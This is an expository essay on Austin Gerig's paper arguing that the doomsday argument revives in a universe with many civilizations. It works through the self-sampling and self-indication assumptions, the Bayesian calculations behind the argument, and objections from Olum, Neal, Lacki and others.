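# Austin Gerig's "The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds"

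## The doomsday argument and the objection that cancels it

Austin Gerig, then at the University of Oxford, posted *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* on 28 September 2012 to the PhilSci-Archive, an online archive for preprints in the philosophy of science. The paper examines what people can infer from their own place in human history. Roughly 70 billion humans have lived so far. Gerig concludes that this fact should make us far more confident that many other civilizations exist and that nearly all civilizations, including ours, die out before they produce trillions of people.

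Gerig starts from the older doomsday argument and the one objection that he thinks defeats it. He then uses that objection as a premise of his own argument.

### From an urn to a birth rank

Suppose an urn holds either 10 balls, numbered 1 to 10, or 1 million balls, numbered 1 to 1 million, and you think the two cases are equally likely. You draw one ball at random, and it is number 7. How confident should you now be that the urn holds 10 balls?

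Bayes' rule gives the answer. Take each hypothesis and multiply its prior probability (what you gave it before the draw) by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true. Then divide by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses. With T₁ for the small urn, T₂ for the large one and D for drawing the 7:

P(T₁ | D) = P(D | T₁) P(T₁) / [P(D | T₁) P(T₁) + P(D | T₂) P(T₂)]

= (1/10 × 1/2) / (1/10 × 1/2 + 1/10⁶ × 1/2)

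≈ 0.99999

A 7 is 100,000 times likelier to come from the small urn, so a single draw is enough to make you nearly certain.

Gerig turns the urn example into the doomsday argument by multiplying the number of balls in each urn by 10¹⁰ and treating the balls as people in order of birth. A person's birth rank is their place in the order of all humans ever born, and he puts it at about 7 × 10¹⁰ for people now alive. Under T₁, only 10¹¹ people will ever live, so humanity dies out within the next few centuries. Under T₂, 10¹⁶ people will ever live. If you can treat your birth rank like the number on the ball, your chance of having exactly that rank is 1/10¹¹ under T₁ and 1/10¹⁶ under T₂. The ratio is again 100,000, so even odds become a probability of 0.99999 that humanity will end soon.

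According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom, 2002), a chapter of his book on anthropic reasoning, the physicist Brandon Carter was the first to think of the doomsday argument but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie put it into print in 1989. The physicists H. B. Nielsen and J. Richard Gott developed their own versions. Bostrom rejects Gott's because it leaves out the prior probabilities. Gerig uses Leslie's.

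Leslie himself stressed that the argument only shifts probabilities, so the result depends on the prior. Bostrom gives an example with two hypotheses, a total of 200 billion humans or a total of 200 trillion, and a prior of 5% for the smaller number. A birth rank of about 60 billion raises the 5% to about 98%. A prior of one in a million would rise only to about one in a thousand. "Doom" is a slightly misleading word, since the argument concerns how many people are still to be born, not what brings births to an end. Carter, in *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, from a 2004 colloquium, allows for either a catastrophe or a gradual decline in numbers that could last a relatively long time.

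### Two assumptions about observers

The urn calculation needs a random draw, but nobody actually drew you at random. The doomsday argument replaces the draw with the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist in your reference class. In the ordinary doomsday argument, that class is all humans, past, present and future.

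The objection rests on a second principle, the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they contain. If humanity lasts and trillions of people live, there are many more people you could have been. Your existence is therefore evidence for a long future, and the doomsday argument leaves this evidence out.

Dennis Dieks, a philosopher of physics, raised the point in 1992. In *No One Knows the Date or the Hour*, Bartha and Hitchcock (1999) agree with Carter and Leslie that, given that we exist, our existing now favours an early end. But our existing at all favours a late one, and in simple cases the two effects cancel.

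The cancellation is exact, and Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, shows it in two lines. Let a be a hypothesis about humanity's future, P(a) its prior probability, n(a) the total number of people who will ever live if it is true, and r your birth rank. Taking account of your existence multiplies the prior by the number of people:

P(a | you exist) ∝ n(a) × P(a)

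Taking account of your rank then multiplies the result by 1/n(a), the chance of having that rank among n(a) people:

P(a | r) ∝ 1/n(a) × n(a) × P(a) = P(a)

This holds for every hypothesis on which at least r people live, and your birth rank rules out the others. In Bostrom's example, taking your existence into account first lowers the probability of the small total from 5% to about 0.005%, because the rival hypothesis contains a thousand times as many people. Taking your birth rank into account then raises it back to 5%, the estimate you started with based on risks such as asteroids, wars and pandemics.

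Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994) had already proved the same result in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* and illustrated it with two roads running north to south, one with few houses and one with many. A house picked at random from all the houses is probably on the road with many. But if you then learn that it is the seventh from the north end, the odds between the roads are even again, because each road has exactly one seventh house.

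Kopf and his colleagues do not claim to have shown that the doomsday argument is absolutely wrong, because whether the doomsday correction is needed depends on which probability you start with. It is unnecessary if you start with the probability that a human history of a given length occurs, but required if you start with the probability that such a history occurs and has you in it. They think the first probability is more basic and easier to derive from any theory of human history.

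A decade later Dieks (2005), in *Reasoning About the Future*, used a similar idea to reach the cancellation without SIA. He argues that we already take the date into account in our ordinary estimates of extinction risk, because we make predictions from them knowing that we live now, a certain time before the possible disasters. If we forgot the date, our degrees of belief ought to change drastically, and they would change back when we learned it again. On this view, the doomsday argument counts the same evidence twice. This makes the objection harder to dismiss than if it depended on SIA, which is controversial.

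### The Devil's Existence

Gerig restates the dispute as his own thought experiment, the Devil's Existence. God creates 1 million numbered rooms and plans to put one person in each, filling them in order. If the Devil exists, he destroys the remaining rooms once the first 10 are full, so no more people are created. You initially think the Devil is as likely to exist as not, and then you find yourself in room 7. The Devil represents whatever might end a civilization early, and your room number represents your birth rank.

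You have two pieces of evidence here. You exist (E), and you are in room 7 (D). Let T₁ now be the theory that the Devil exists and T₂ the theory that he does not. Bayes' rule requires a product of three terms for each theory:

P(D | E, T) × P(E | T) × P(T)

The first term, your chance of being in room 7 given that you exist, is 1/10 if the Devil exists and 1/10⁶ if he does not. The last term, the prior, is 1/2 in both cases. Only the middle term, the probability that you exist, is difficult to determine.

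Suppose first that you are equally likely to exist either way. The middle term is then the same for both theories and drops out:

P(T₁ | D, E) = (1/10 × 1/2) / (1/10 × 1/2 + 1/10⁶ × 1/2) ≈ 0.99999

This is the urn again, and the Devil almost certainly exists.

Gerig finds the supposition hard to believe. A person who plays the lottery a million times has a better chance of winning than one who plays ten times, and he thinks existing is much like a lottery: a great many things could have gone differently so that his parents had some other child. So he asks the reader to imagine God filling each room by a random pick from a very large but finite pool of N possible people. As long as N is far larger than the number of rooms, your chance of existing is about 10/N if the Devil exists and about 10⁶/N if he does not. The two products become:

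Devil: 1/10 × 10/N × 1/2 = 1/(2N)

No Devil: 1/10⁶ × 10⁶/N × 1/2 = 1/(2N)

The two products are equal, so the probability that the Devil exists is still 1/2. Finding yourself in room 7 raises the odds that he exists by a factor of 100,000, and finding that you exist lowers them by the same factor. The size of the pool, N, doesn't affect the answer here because it appears in both products and cancels.

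### What the two sides disagree about

The calculations in both versions are correct. Olum isolates the disagreement with a similar story, in which God tosses a fair coin and creates 10 people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You look at your room number and find that you are in one of the first ten. Leslie and Bostrom give heads a probability of 1/2 before you look and 0.99 afterwards. Olum gives tails a probability of 0.99 before you look, since 1,000 possible people would be right to believe the coin landed tails and only ten would be right to believe it landed heads. After you look, he gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each.

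All three agree that if God skipped the coin and created both groups, you should think you are very likely to be in the large group before you look, and equally likely to be in either group afterward. They disagree about whether people who only might have existed should be counted in the same way as people who do exist.

Olum then replaces God with an experimenter who has a very large pool of volunteers, each alone in a waiting room. You are one of them. She can run the experiment in two ways:

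- Random protocol: she tosses a fair coin. On heads she picks 10 volunteers at random and puts them in rooms 1 to 10. On tails she picks 1,000 at random, for rooms 1 to 1,000.
- Guaranteed protocol: she tosses the coin as before, but you are always among the people she picks, along with 9 others on heads or 999 others on tails. She then assigns the rooms at random.

Under the random protocol, being picked is evidence for tails, because it is 100 times more likely on tails. Your probability for tails should rise to 0.99, and learning that your room is among the first ten brings it back to 1/2. Under the guaranteed protocol, you knew that she would pick you, so you learn nothing when she does. Your probability for heads stays at 1/2 until you learn that your room number is low, which raises it to 0.99. Olum expects everyone to accept both answers. The doomsday argument works if being born is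 like the guaranteed protocol and fails if it is like the random one.

He has several reasons for choosing the random protocol, and the best is symmetry, since everyone in a room can then reason in the same way. Under the guaranteed protocol, at most nine other people can reason as you do, because the experimenter cannot guarantee places to more people than she will need on heads. Anyone else in the thousand rooms must have started with different information. To say that birth is like this, you would have to hold that your own existence was necessary while most other people's depended on the coin. The fact that you exist doesn't show that your existence was necessary, since a volunteer under the random protocol also knows that the experimenter picked her.

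Another of his reasons concerns the reference class. Suppose God flips a coin and creates ten humans on heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails, with the humans always in the first ten rooms. You are one of the humans. On Leslie and Bostrom's method, the probability of heads is 0.99 if chimpanzees belong to your reference class and 1/2 if they do not, so you have to decide a question about chimpanzees' minds even though you already know you are not a chimpanzee. Olum's method gives 1/2 in either case.

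Kopf and colleagues quote Leslie's reply to this family of objections. In an ordinary lottery, the players exist whether or not they get a ticket, so holding a ticket can suggest that many were sold. But nobody was waiting to be born, so Leslie says it is wrong to treat ourselves as if we had once been "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied". This is a fair complaint about the random protocol, whose waiting rooms have no counterpart in real life. But it doesn't make the guaranteed protocol any more realistic, and Olum's point about symmetry still stands against that one. Olum seems to have the better argument, though it is less decisive than the neat algebra makes it look.

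The dispute continues in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), where Brewer, Lewis and Goodman take account of a reasoner's existence but still keep the doomsday factor of 1/n, where n is the total number of humans. They include the birth rank, r, in their description of the reasoner, Alice. For Alice to exist, the human at rank r must have her traits, and once n is at least r, a longer future doesn't make that more likely. They then multiply by 1/n for the chance that she is the one selected from all humans who ever live. If they left her rank out of the description, a factor of n would appear, but learning her rank would add another 1/n and cancel it. They would then have one factor of n and two of 1/n, whereas Olum has one of each. The original disagreement remains, now over whether the extra selection corresponds to anything.

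Gerig sides with Olum. For a single civilization, he accepts that existing people are like random picks from a pool of possible people, that the two shifts cancel, and that we learn nothing new about when humanity will end from a low birth rank. But he denies that the shifts cancel in a universe with a great many civilizations, because you would almost certainly exist there whether they were short-lived or long-lived.

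## What Gerig assumes about possible people

The number of possible people, N, cancels out of Gerig's calculation for a single civilization, but it matters a great deal when there are many. You are almost certain to exist in a universe full of civilizations only if N is finite and much smaller than the number of people in that universe.

### A formula with a ceiling

Gerig gives the formula in a footnote. Each existing person is one draw from the pool, and the draws are with replacement, so the same possible person can come up again. Any one draw has a chance of 1/N of being you and 1 − 1/N of being someone else. If x people exist, you are missing only if all x draws turned out to be someone else, which has probability (1 − 1/N)^x. So:

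P(you exist) = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^x

When x is far smaller than N, (1 − 1/N)^x is about 1 − x/N, and your chance of existing is about x/N, which is SIA's weighting. When x is far larger than N, (1 − 1/N)^x is almost zero and your chance of existing is about 1. A pool of only 1,000 possible people shows the change:

| People who exist (x) | Chance that you are one of them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.095 |
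| 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 |

SIA without a limit would favour each row of the table over the one above it by a factor of ten. Gerig's rule is SIA with a limit, which it reaches once x is a few times N. It therefore favours each row by the same factor at the top of the table but not at the bottom, where extra people add nothing.

Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, had already used a formula of this form in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He proposes that you treat everything you remember as evidence only that someone with exactly those memories exists. Gerig credits him with first noticing that, if the universe is already large enough to make your existence likely, you have no reason to prefer a larger one. For most of his puzzles, though, Neal sets aside universes big enough to contain exact duplicates of an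 observer, and Gerig's argument depends on those universes.

### What counts as one possible person

Gerig sets N at 2^(10^15), a figure he takes from the physicist Don Page, based on the number of possible neural connections in the human brain. If a brain has 10^15 possible connections, each either present or absent, it can be wired in 2^(10^15) ways. That number has about 300 trillion digits. Gerig says the exact value doesn't matter as long as it is very large and finite.

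Gerig's argument requires a finite pool of possible people. If the pool were infinite, no finite number of draws would bring your chance of existing near 1, and there would be no ceiling. In *A Stranger Priority?*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that defends SIA, Carlsmith (2022) also pictures possible people waiting in a hat. He admits that the picture makes most sense if the hat holds a finite number of them.

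Gerig also distinguishes a possible person from that person's instances, which are their actual embodiments. A large universe may contain many instances of the same person. Gerig writes that he could have had red hair instead of brown, or perhaps even have been a jovian, an inhabitant of Jupiter. All of these would be instances of one possible person and would together count once towards N.

This fits badly with a count based on brains. An instance of Gerig could have red hair, since hair color doesn't affect the brain's wiring. But a jovian could be an instance of him only if its brain had his wiring, and he thinks a monkey is very unlikely to be one of his instances. Wiring also changes as people learn, so each person has a great many patterns over a lifetime, and it is unclear which of them is the person. Most of the 2^(10^15) patterns would presumably not make a working brain, so it is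 hard to believe that each is equally likely to be drawn. Page's number is perhaps best read as a generous upper limit. The formula can still hold with a smaller number, but Gerig never says what makes two instances the same person.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom. Physicists have narrowed their search for a final theory to two candidates, which they consider equally plausible. Under T₁ the universe contains a trillion trillion observers (10²⁴), and under T₂ it contains a trillion times as many (10³⁶). The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because T₂ has more observers and is therefore already about a trillion times more likely.

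Olum accepts that she is right if the two theories really were equally likely beforehand. Gerig thinks that treating people as draws from a pool does not commit him to this, and he has several replies.

Gerig starts with observers who differ from us in a way we can check. Suppose there are h humans, and you wonder whether there are also j jovians. If there are, your chance of existing rises from h/N to (h + j)/N, but your chance of being human, given that you exist, falls from 1 to h/(h + j). The product is h/N either way, so you learn nothing about whether jovians exist. The result holds even if a jovian is much less likely than a human to be you, because the weight you give jovians also cancels. This is a sound reply to a cruder version of the objection, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's own story, because his philosopher cannot tell that she is not one of the extra observers.

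Gerig then reverses the story. Scientists find traces of a vast, extinct alien civilization and have two theories about how many observers it produced. The preprint gives both numbers as a trillion trillion, evidently by mistake, since the second civilization must be a trillion times larger for the example to work. A philosopher who uses SSA and includes the aliens in her reference class announces that the smaller civilization is about a trillion times more likely, because otherwise she would almost certainly have been an alien. Under Gerig's rule, the two theories remain equally likely.

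Later writers have made the same point with other examples. In one of Carlsmith's, Earth is at the centre of a finite sphere of space, and the rival theories differ only in how many observers live farther out. Under SIA, the question is one for astronomers, while SSA favours the smaller sphere. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, imagines archaeologists who find evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans just like us, and a philosopher who tells them their data must be wrong. A defender of SSA could exclude aliens from the reference class, but it is harder to justify excluding people exactly like us.

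The mirror case is awkward for Gerig too, because his cancellation works only if your existence was not already certain. In a universe so large that you were bound to exist, jovians cannot raise your chance of existing, so nothing offsets the lower chance of being human. Finding yourself human is then evidence that jovians are rare, just as it is under SSA. How strong this evidence is depends on how likely a jovian is to be you. Gerig says that his approach removes the problem of choosing a reference class and leaves a "much more palatable" one, estimating which kinds of creature could be your instances. But in a universe this large, estimating that looks a lot like choosing a reference class.

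Gerig next replies that N may be smaller than the philosopher supposes. If there are fewer than a trillion trillion possible people, she was likely to exist under either theory and has little reason to prefer T₂. If the physicists' experiment then rules T₂ out, Gerig thinks she should doubt her estimate of N before accepting that her existence was a trillion-to-one fluke. This is reasonable in itself, but it conflicts with his own estimate of N, 2^(10^15), which is far larger than a trillion trillion (about 2^80).

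He also points out that other theories could supply the missing people. Once T₂ is ruled out, the philosopher can suppose that T₁ describes the universe correctly but that there are many such universes, or many quantum worlds. She would be astonished by the experiment only if she were sure, at odds of a trillion to one, that every such theory is false. *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) makes a similar point, that Bostrom's story works only if there is no multiverse or if the other universes are much like this one.

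This explains why she could take the result calmly. But she is now nearly certain of a multiverse without having made any astronomical observations. *How to Select Observers* (2020) locates the error in an earlier step. It holds that you should expect to be in a crowded region if both kinds exist, but that the number of observers should have no effect when you are choosing which of two theories is true. On that view, Gerig makes the same mistake as the presumptuous philosopher.

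### Olum's crank theory and what the ceiling leaves over

Olum, who defends SIA, had given an example that poses a worse problem for it. A crank believes that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies of itself on "other planes". Every reputable scientist thinks this is garbage, but the chance that they are all wrong is surely greater than 1 in 10^(10^100), so SIA implies that the crank is probably right.

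Olum answers that a theory's starting probability should perhaps fall as the universe it describes gets larger. He compares this to a stranger's offer to give you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today. If you refuse, and would still refuse if the stranger promised $10 million, your trust must fall at least as fast as the payoff grows. If theories of the universe work like this, the presumptuous philosopher is wrong as well, because T₂'s low starting probability cancels the advantage it gets from having more observers.

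Gerig's ceiling makes this unnecessary. If you already take seriously a multiverse in which you were almost certain to exist, the crank's extra planets cannot make you any more likely to exist, so a theory that started with a probability of one in a thousand becomes no more probable relative to the multiverse. The ceiling also improves on SIA by answering the complaint in Milan Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier than Few?* that SIA makes any universe with infinitely many observers infinitely more likely than a finite one. For Gerig, an infinite universe has no advantage over a finite one that is large enough.

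However, it does not affect the comparison between a small universe and a large one. In Gerig's example, your chance of existing is 10/N with a single short-lived civilization and about 1 with enough of them. Your existence therefore favours many civilizations over one by a factor of N/10, which by his figure has about 300 trillion digits. The factor was only a trillion for Bostrom's philosopher, who was meant to seem absurdly overconfident.

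Gerig accepts the result. He writes that you should drastically increase your belief that many other civilizations exist, whatever that belief was to begin with. He adds that this supports only the general idea, and that how and where they exist is still open. That makes the conclusion sound milder, but it is hard to see what astronomers could find that would outweigh such a factor. The objection to SIA seems to apply again here, to a different pair of theories and with much greater force.

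Gerig also concedes, in another footnote, that even in a large universe with many civilizations, the doomsday argument fails if the number of existing people is always far below N. His value of N is so large that civilizations around every star that telescopes can see would still contain far too few people.

### The case for SIA without a ceiling

Carlsmith and Adelstein defend SIA in its unlimited form. Carlsmith counts every observer who has exactly your evidence, including exact copies, and no one else. He finds it implausible that each additional person would count for less than the one before.

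Gerig can answer that you either exist or you don't, so further draws cannot make you exist more. An example from Carlsmith tests any rule of this kind. God tosses a coin and creates ten people whichever way it lands. On heads, one gets a red jacket and the others get blue, and on tails all ten get red. You see that yours is red, which should favour tails by ten to one. Yet if the ten are otherwise identical, someone like you in a red jacket exists either way, so a rule based only on this fact would leave you at even odds. Gerig avoids this mistake by also assuming that the instance you now are is a random pick from all your instances. Your chance of a red jacket is then 1/10 on heads and 1 on tails. The same assumption lets a low birth rank count as evidence of an early end.

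Both defenders think the alternatives to SIA are worse than the presumptuous philosopher. Carlsmith argues that under SSA, you could be nearly certain how a fair coin will land before anyone tosses it, because one result would lead to the creation of a million more people. Adelstein imagines a bomb that will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up as 47. He argues that if humanity would otherwise have an enormous future, anyone who rejects SIA should expect the number to be 47.

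Adelstein also tries to make the philosopher's reasoning look natural with an example. Suppose there are a googolplex of eggs, each of which would hatch into a different person, and either all of them hatch or only a few million do. If you hatch, you have excellent evidence that they all did. The example is persuasive, but it supports Gerig at least as well as it supports unlimited SIA, because the number of eggs is fixed and nothing could make your hatching more likely once they all hatch.

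Carlsmith admits that SIA has problems. He thinks its best version probably makes you certain that the universe is infinite, but often leaves open which infinite universe you are in, because settling that requires comparing one infinity with another. He still thinks it is worth considering whether to accept the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, partly because nobody should be certain of SIA. Someone who was 90% confident in SIA and 10% in SSA might end up only about 90% confident in T₂, even when the other evidence favoured T₁.

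*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes a conflict between SIA and observation. SIA favours a crowded universe, but astronomers have found nobody else. Anyone who accepts SIA would therefore need some process that keeps the number of observers down, and the paper suggests a destructive "infection". The ceiling eases this conflict because, if the universe as a whole already holds enough people, your existence is no reason to expect others nearby.

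Brewer and colleagues apply a formula like Gerig's to the abundance of life. Their reasoner, Alice, starts by treating every order of magnitude as equally likely for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet, down to some tiny lower limit. If she takes into account only the fact that she exists, she becomes 99.9% sure that this chance is above one in a thousand. They find this presumptuous, and their extra selection step removes that confidence, leaving evidence against universes in which observers were unlikely to arise anywhere. Their formula therefore also levels off, but it does so once the universe is likely to contain an observer of any kind, whereas Gerig's levels off only when the universe is likely to contain you. Much of the dispute is about whether you should treat as your evidence the fact that you exist or only the fact that some observer does.

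### Which worlds could supply the people

Gerig uses "worlds" to mean regions of space too far apart to affect one another, separate universes, or the branches of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch. His formula uses only the total number of people, so he doesn't have to choose between these meanings. In *Are There Many Worlds?* (2014), Gerig proposes an indirect way to detect such worlds. If there are many, a typical observer should find that past conditions were unusually favourable to their existence, for example that the population grew quickly before their birth and stopped growing afterwards.

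Olum complained that, for supporters of the doomsday argument, humanity's prospects depend on whether there are civilizations that can never communicate with us. Gerig's version has the same oddity, since a low birth rank is bad news only if enough people live elsewhere. Under unlimited SIA, humanity's prospects don't depend on whether those people exist.

Quantum branches are the most doubtful source of people. Wilson (2017), in *The Quantum Doomsday Argument*, shows that if branches constantly split and you count each one equally, nearly everyone lives at the latest times, and you should expect the world to end almost at once. SIA would cancel this effect, but Wilson prefers to weight branches as physicists do, by the Born rule, the standard rule for quantum probabilities. Splitting a branch divides its weight without adding to it, so the quantum version of the argument fails, while the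 ordinary doomsday argument is unaffected. Wilson also suggests treating each branch as an alternative possible world, with only our own being actual. If he is right, people in other branches are merely possible, and Gerig would have to find his extra people in distant regions of space or in other universes.

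## The calculation with many civilizations

Gerig repeats the Devil's Existence thought experiment in a universe that may hold more than one civilization. God fills either a single set of rooms, as before, or a set in each of so many parallel worlds that every possible person almost certainly exists. If the Devil exists, he destroys the extra rooms in every world, so each civilization has 10 people. Otherwise, each has 1 million. You give each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, and then you find yourself in room 7.

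### Four theories

For each theory, we again multiply your chance of being in room 7 given that you exist, your chance of existing, and the theory's prior probability. N is the number of possible people.

- One short-lived civilization: 1/10 × 10/N × 1/4 = 1/(4N)
- Many short-lived civilizations: 1/10 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/40
- One long-lived civilization: 1/10⁶ × 10⁶/N × 1/4 = 1/(4N)
- Many long-lived civilizations: 1/10⁶ × 1 × 1/4 = 1/(4 × 10⁶)

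N is so large that 1/(4N) is practically zero, which leaves only the two theories with many civilizations. Dividing each product by the sum of all four gives a probability of 0.99999 for many short-lived civilizations and 0.00001 for many long-lived ones. You almost certainly exist under both theories, so your existence doesn't offset the evidence from your room number.

The probability of 0.99999 depends on the equal priors. If you had first thought that many long-lived civilizations were a thousand times more likely than many short-lived ones, the factor of 100,000 from your room number would make the odds 100 to 1 in favor of short-lived ones.

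Gerig checks that the result does not depend on all civilizations having the same fate. He adds two theories in which the Devil strikes each civilization with probability 1/2, one with a single civilization and one with many, and gives all six theories equal priors. In the new theory with many civilizations, the average civilization has about 500,000 people and only one of them is in room 7, so your chance of being in room 7 is about 1 in 500,000. If every civilization were short-lived, it would be 1 in 10. The posterior probability is 0.00002 for the new theory with many civilizations and 0.99997 for the theory with many short-lived civilizations.

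### Where "many" and "short-lived" come from

Gerig calculates the probabilities only under his own rule, but we can get the results for the other two rules by changing the middle term, your chance of existing. Under SSA alone, with everyone in the universe in the reference class, that term is the same for all four theories. Under SIA without a limit, it is proportional to the number of people. The SIA column assumes that the two theories with many civilizations have the same number of civilizations.

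| Theory | SSA alone | SIA without a limit | Gerig's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short-lived civilization | about 1/2 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Many short-lived civilizations | about 1/2 | about 1/2 | 0.99999 |
| One long-lived civilization | 0.000005 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Many long-lived civilizations | 0.000005 | about 1/2 | 0.00001 |

SSA alone implies only that civilizations are short-lived, and SIA alone implies only that there are many. Gerig's conclusion that there are many short-lived civilizations requires two steps. He infers that there are many from SIA's weighting, which applies until your existence is nearly certain, and that they are short-lived from treating yourself as a random pick among your own instances.

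### How many civilizations the argument needs

Gerig concedes that the argument fails if the number of existing people is always far smaller than N. To check this, suppose there are M civilizations. Your chance of existing is then about 10M/N if they are short-lived and 10⁶M/N if they are long-lived. Multiplying by your chance of being in room 7 gives M/N in both cases, so the odds do not change, just as with one civilization.

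For larger M, his full formula for existence gives the odds of short-lived over long-lived, starting from even:

10⁵ × [1 − (1 − 1/N)^(10M)] / [1 − (1 − 1/N)^(10⁶M)]

| Number of civilizations (M) | Odds for short-lived over long-lived |
|---|---|
| Far below N/10⁶ | 1 to 1 |
| N/10⁶ | 1.6 to 1 |
| N/10⁵ | 10 to 1 |
| N/1,000 | about 1,000 to 1 |
| N/10 | 63,000 to 1 |
| N or more | about 100,000 to 1 |

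In the row for N/1,000, long-lived civilizations would hold 1,000 times N people, so you would almost certainly exist. Short-lived ones would hold only N/100, so you would have about a 1% chance of existing. Your existence therefore favours long-lived civilizations by 100 to 1, but your room number favours short-lived ones by 100,000 to 1, which leaves short-lived ones favoured by 1,000 to 1. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* holds that any view other than SIA must accept the doomsday argument. Gerig's rule fits that claim, since the doomsday conclusion appears exactly where his rule departs from SIA.

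Almost all of the rise happens as M grows by a factor of a million. That range is tiny compared with N, so a universe is almost certainly either far too small for the argument or more than large enough.

Despite this concession, Gerig's argument does not require you to know that the universe holds N people, which nobody knows. If you give even a very small probability to a universe that large, his rule raises it almost to 1, because you would probably not exist otherwise. To reject his conclusion on the ground that the universe is too small, you would have to be almost certain that it is. However, this defence uses the same enormous factor that makes his rule look presumptuous, so it will not persuade anyone who already distrusts that factor.

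### A coin of unknown bias

Leslie and Olum had both briefly considered a doomsday argument with many worlds and found that it predicts nothing. In Olum's version, God repeats his fair coin toss many times, which almost always produces many small groups of ten people and many large groups of a thousand. Before you look at your room number, you expect to be in a large group. If your number turns out to be ten or less, the chance that you are in a small group is about 1/2, because every group has exactly ten such rooms.

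Olum uses this against Leslie, whose doomsday prediction holds only if God tosses the coin once. Leslie accepts this restriction, and says that in such cases we should not estimate probabilities by asking which bets would win most over endless repetitions. Olum finds it strange that a system of probability would give odds so different from those a bettor should accept.

Gerig objects that the set-up already assumes how often civilizations die early, which is the interesting question. If a fair coin decides every civilization's fate, then half of them die early, and everyone in the story knows it. He thinks it "rather silly" to ask people how likely a fair coin is to land heads, and isn't surprised that they answer 1/2. We don't know the real frequency, so we should ask how biased the coin is, and a low room number is evidence about that.

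This seems right, and it is consistent with Olum's arithmetic. Olum's universe is the theory Gerig adds in his check, where the Devil strikes half of all civilizations. Someone sure of that theory would still give their own civilization an even chance of being struck after seeing a low room number. Neal had drawn the same distinction in 2006. He writes that SSA gives no doomsday effect if you know how the total number of individuals varies between intelligent species. But he adds that a low birth rank does have an effect when you are unsure whether advanced technology usually destroys a species or usually protects it, because it shifts you towards thinking that technology usually destroys them.

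The size of the shift still depends on which rates of early death you consider. If the only possible rates were 0 and 1/2, being in room 7 would favour 1/2 by just two to one. Gerig's figure is much larger because he includes a theory in which no civilization survives and gives it a substantial prior.

### Neal's objection to the random pick

With many civilizations, your chance of being in room 7 is 1/10 or 1/10⁶ only if your current instance is picked at random from all your instances and those instances are spread evenly over the rooms. Gerig mentions a variant in which God puts monkeys in the last 999,990 rooms. If none of the monkeys could be an instance of you, your chance of being in room 7 would be 1/10 whether or not the Devil exists, and there would be no shift towards doom. The argument therefore requires that the people of a long future could have been you.

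Neal's rule, full non-indexical conditioning, doesn't use the random pick. It conditions only on the fact that someone has your exact memories, including that of being in room 7. Every civilization has one room 7, whether it has 10 people or 1 million. Someone with your memories is therefore equally likely to exist under both theories with many civilizations, and each theory ends with a probability of about 1/2, as under unlimited SIA. In Neal's terms, only the number of species that reach your birth rank matters, not how long they last afterwards.

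In a large enough universe, though, the same reasoning makes almost all evidence useless. Neal estimates that there are at least 2^(10^11) possible sets of human memories, a number with about 30 billion digits. Even on generous assumptions, the observable universe would hold only about 10⁴² observers, too few for anyone else to be likely to share your exact memories. But in a universe big enough for Gerig's argument, someone with those memories almost certainly exists whichever theory is true. Lacki's *The Noonday Argument* (2021) gives an example. If we watch a gram of material for a century and see no radioactive decays, we should conclude that its half-life is longer than a nanosecond. Yet in an infinite universe, some copy of us would see no decays even if the half-life were shorter. If our evidence is only that someone sees no decays, it gives us no reason to think the half-life is longer.

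Neal admits that his rule has this problem in infinite universes and sets those universes aside, but doing so doesn't help us judge Gerig's argument. To learn anything from observation in a universe full of duplicates, you need to consider how common your observations would be, as well as whether anyone makes them. Gerig's random pick is a natural way to do this, so it is hard to reject it just to avoid the doomsday conclusion.

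It has odd results of its own, however. Neal imagines a Himalayan village of about 100 people who know that nobody in the world lives higher, and who think the world's population is equally likely to be a few million or a few billion. Under SSA, their altitude favours a few million by a thousand to one. Gerig's rule avoids this conclusion if there is only one inhabited planet. But in a universe with enough planets, it would lead the villagers to conclude that inhabited planets usually hold millions of people rather than billions.

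### Lacki's objection and his alternative

Lacki argues that this kind of sampling leads to solipsism, the belief that you are the only conscious being. Suppose you give solipsism a probability of one in a billion. A randomly chosen observer is certain to be you if solipsism is true, but has a one in 100 billion chance of being you if the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived were all conscious. This difference multiplies the odds of solipsism by 100 billion, making it about 99% likely. If you treat yourself as a random moment of experience instead of a random person, the factor is about 3 × 10¹⁷, and the same reasoning implies that you should doubt you existed yesterday.

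Lacki himself supplies an answer that weakens the objection. If there is only one conscious person, it could be any of the 100 billion. Dividing the one in a billion equally among them gives the version in which it is you an initial probability of one in 10²⁰. Multiplying that by 100 billion only brings it back to one in a billion. This answer does not remove the doomsday argument, because a short-lived civilization always contains the early people and never only the late ones. A person can therefore accept sampling and reject solipsism but still expect doom.

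Lacki does not want to accept doom either. His alternative, Fine Graining with Auxiliary Indexicals, separates facts about what the world contains from facts about where you are in it, and lets only the first kind change the probabilities of theories. Suppose an experiment lasts either one day, Monday, or two days, Monday and Tuesday, and you wake each day with no memory of any earlier one. You think both lengths equally likely, then learn that today is Monday. A Monday waking happens either way, so you have learned only where you are, and Lacki keeps the odds even. Your birth rank works the same way, since someone is born at that rank in both a short history and a long one.

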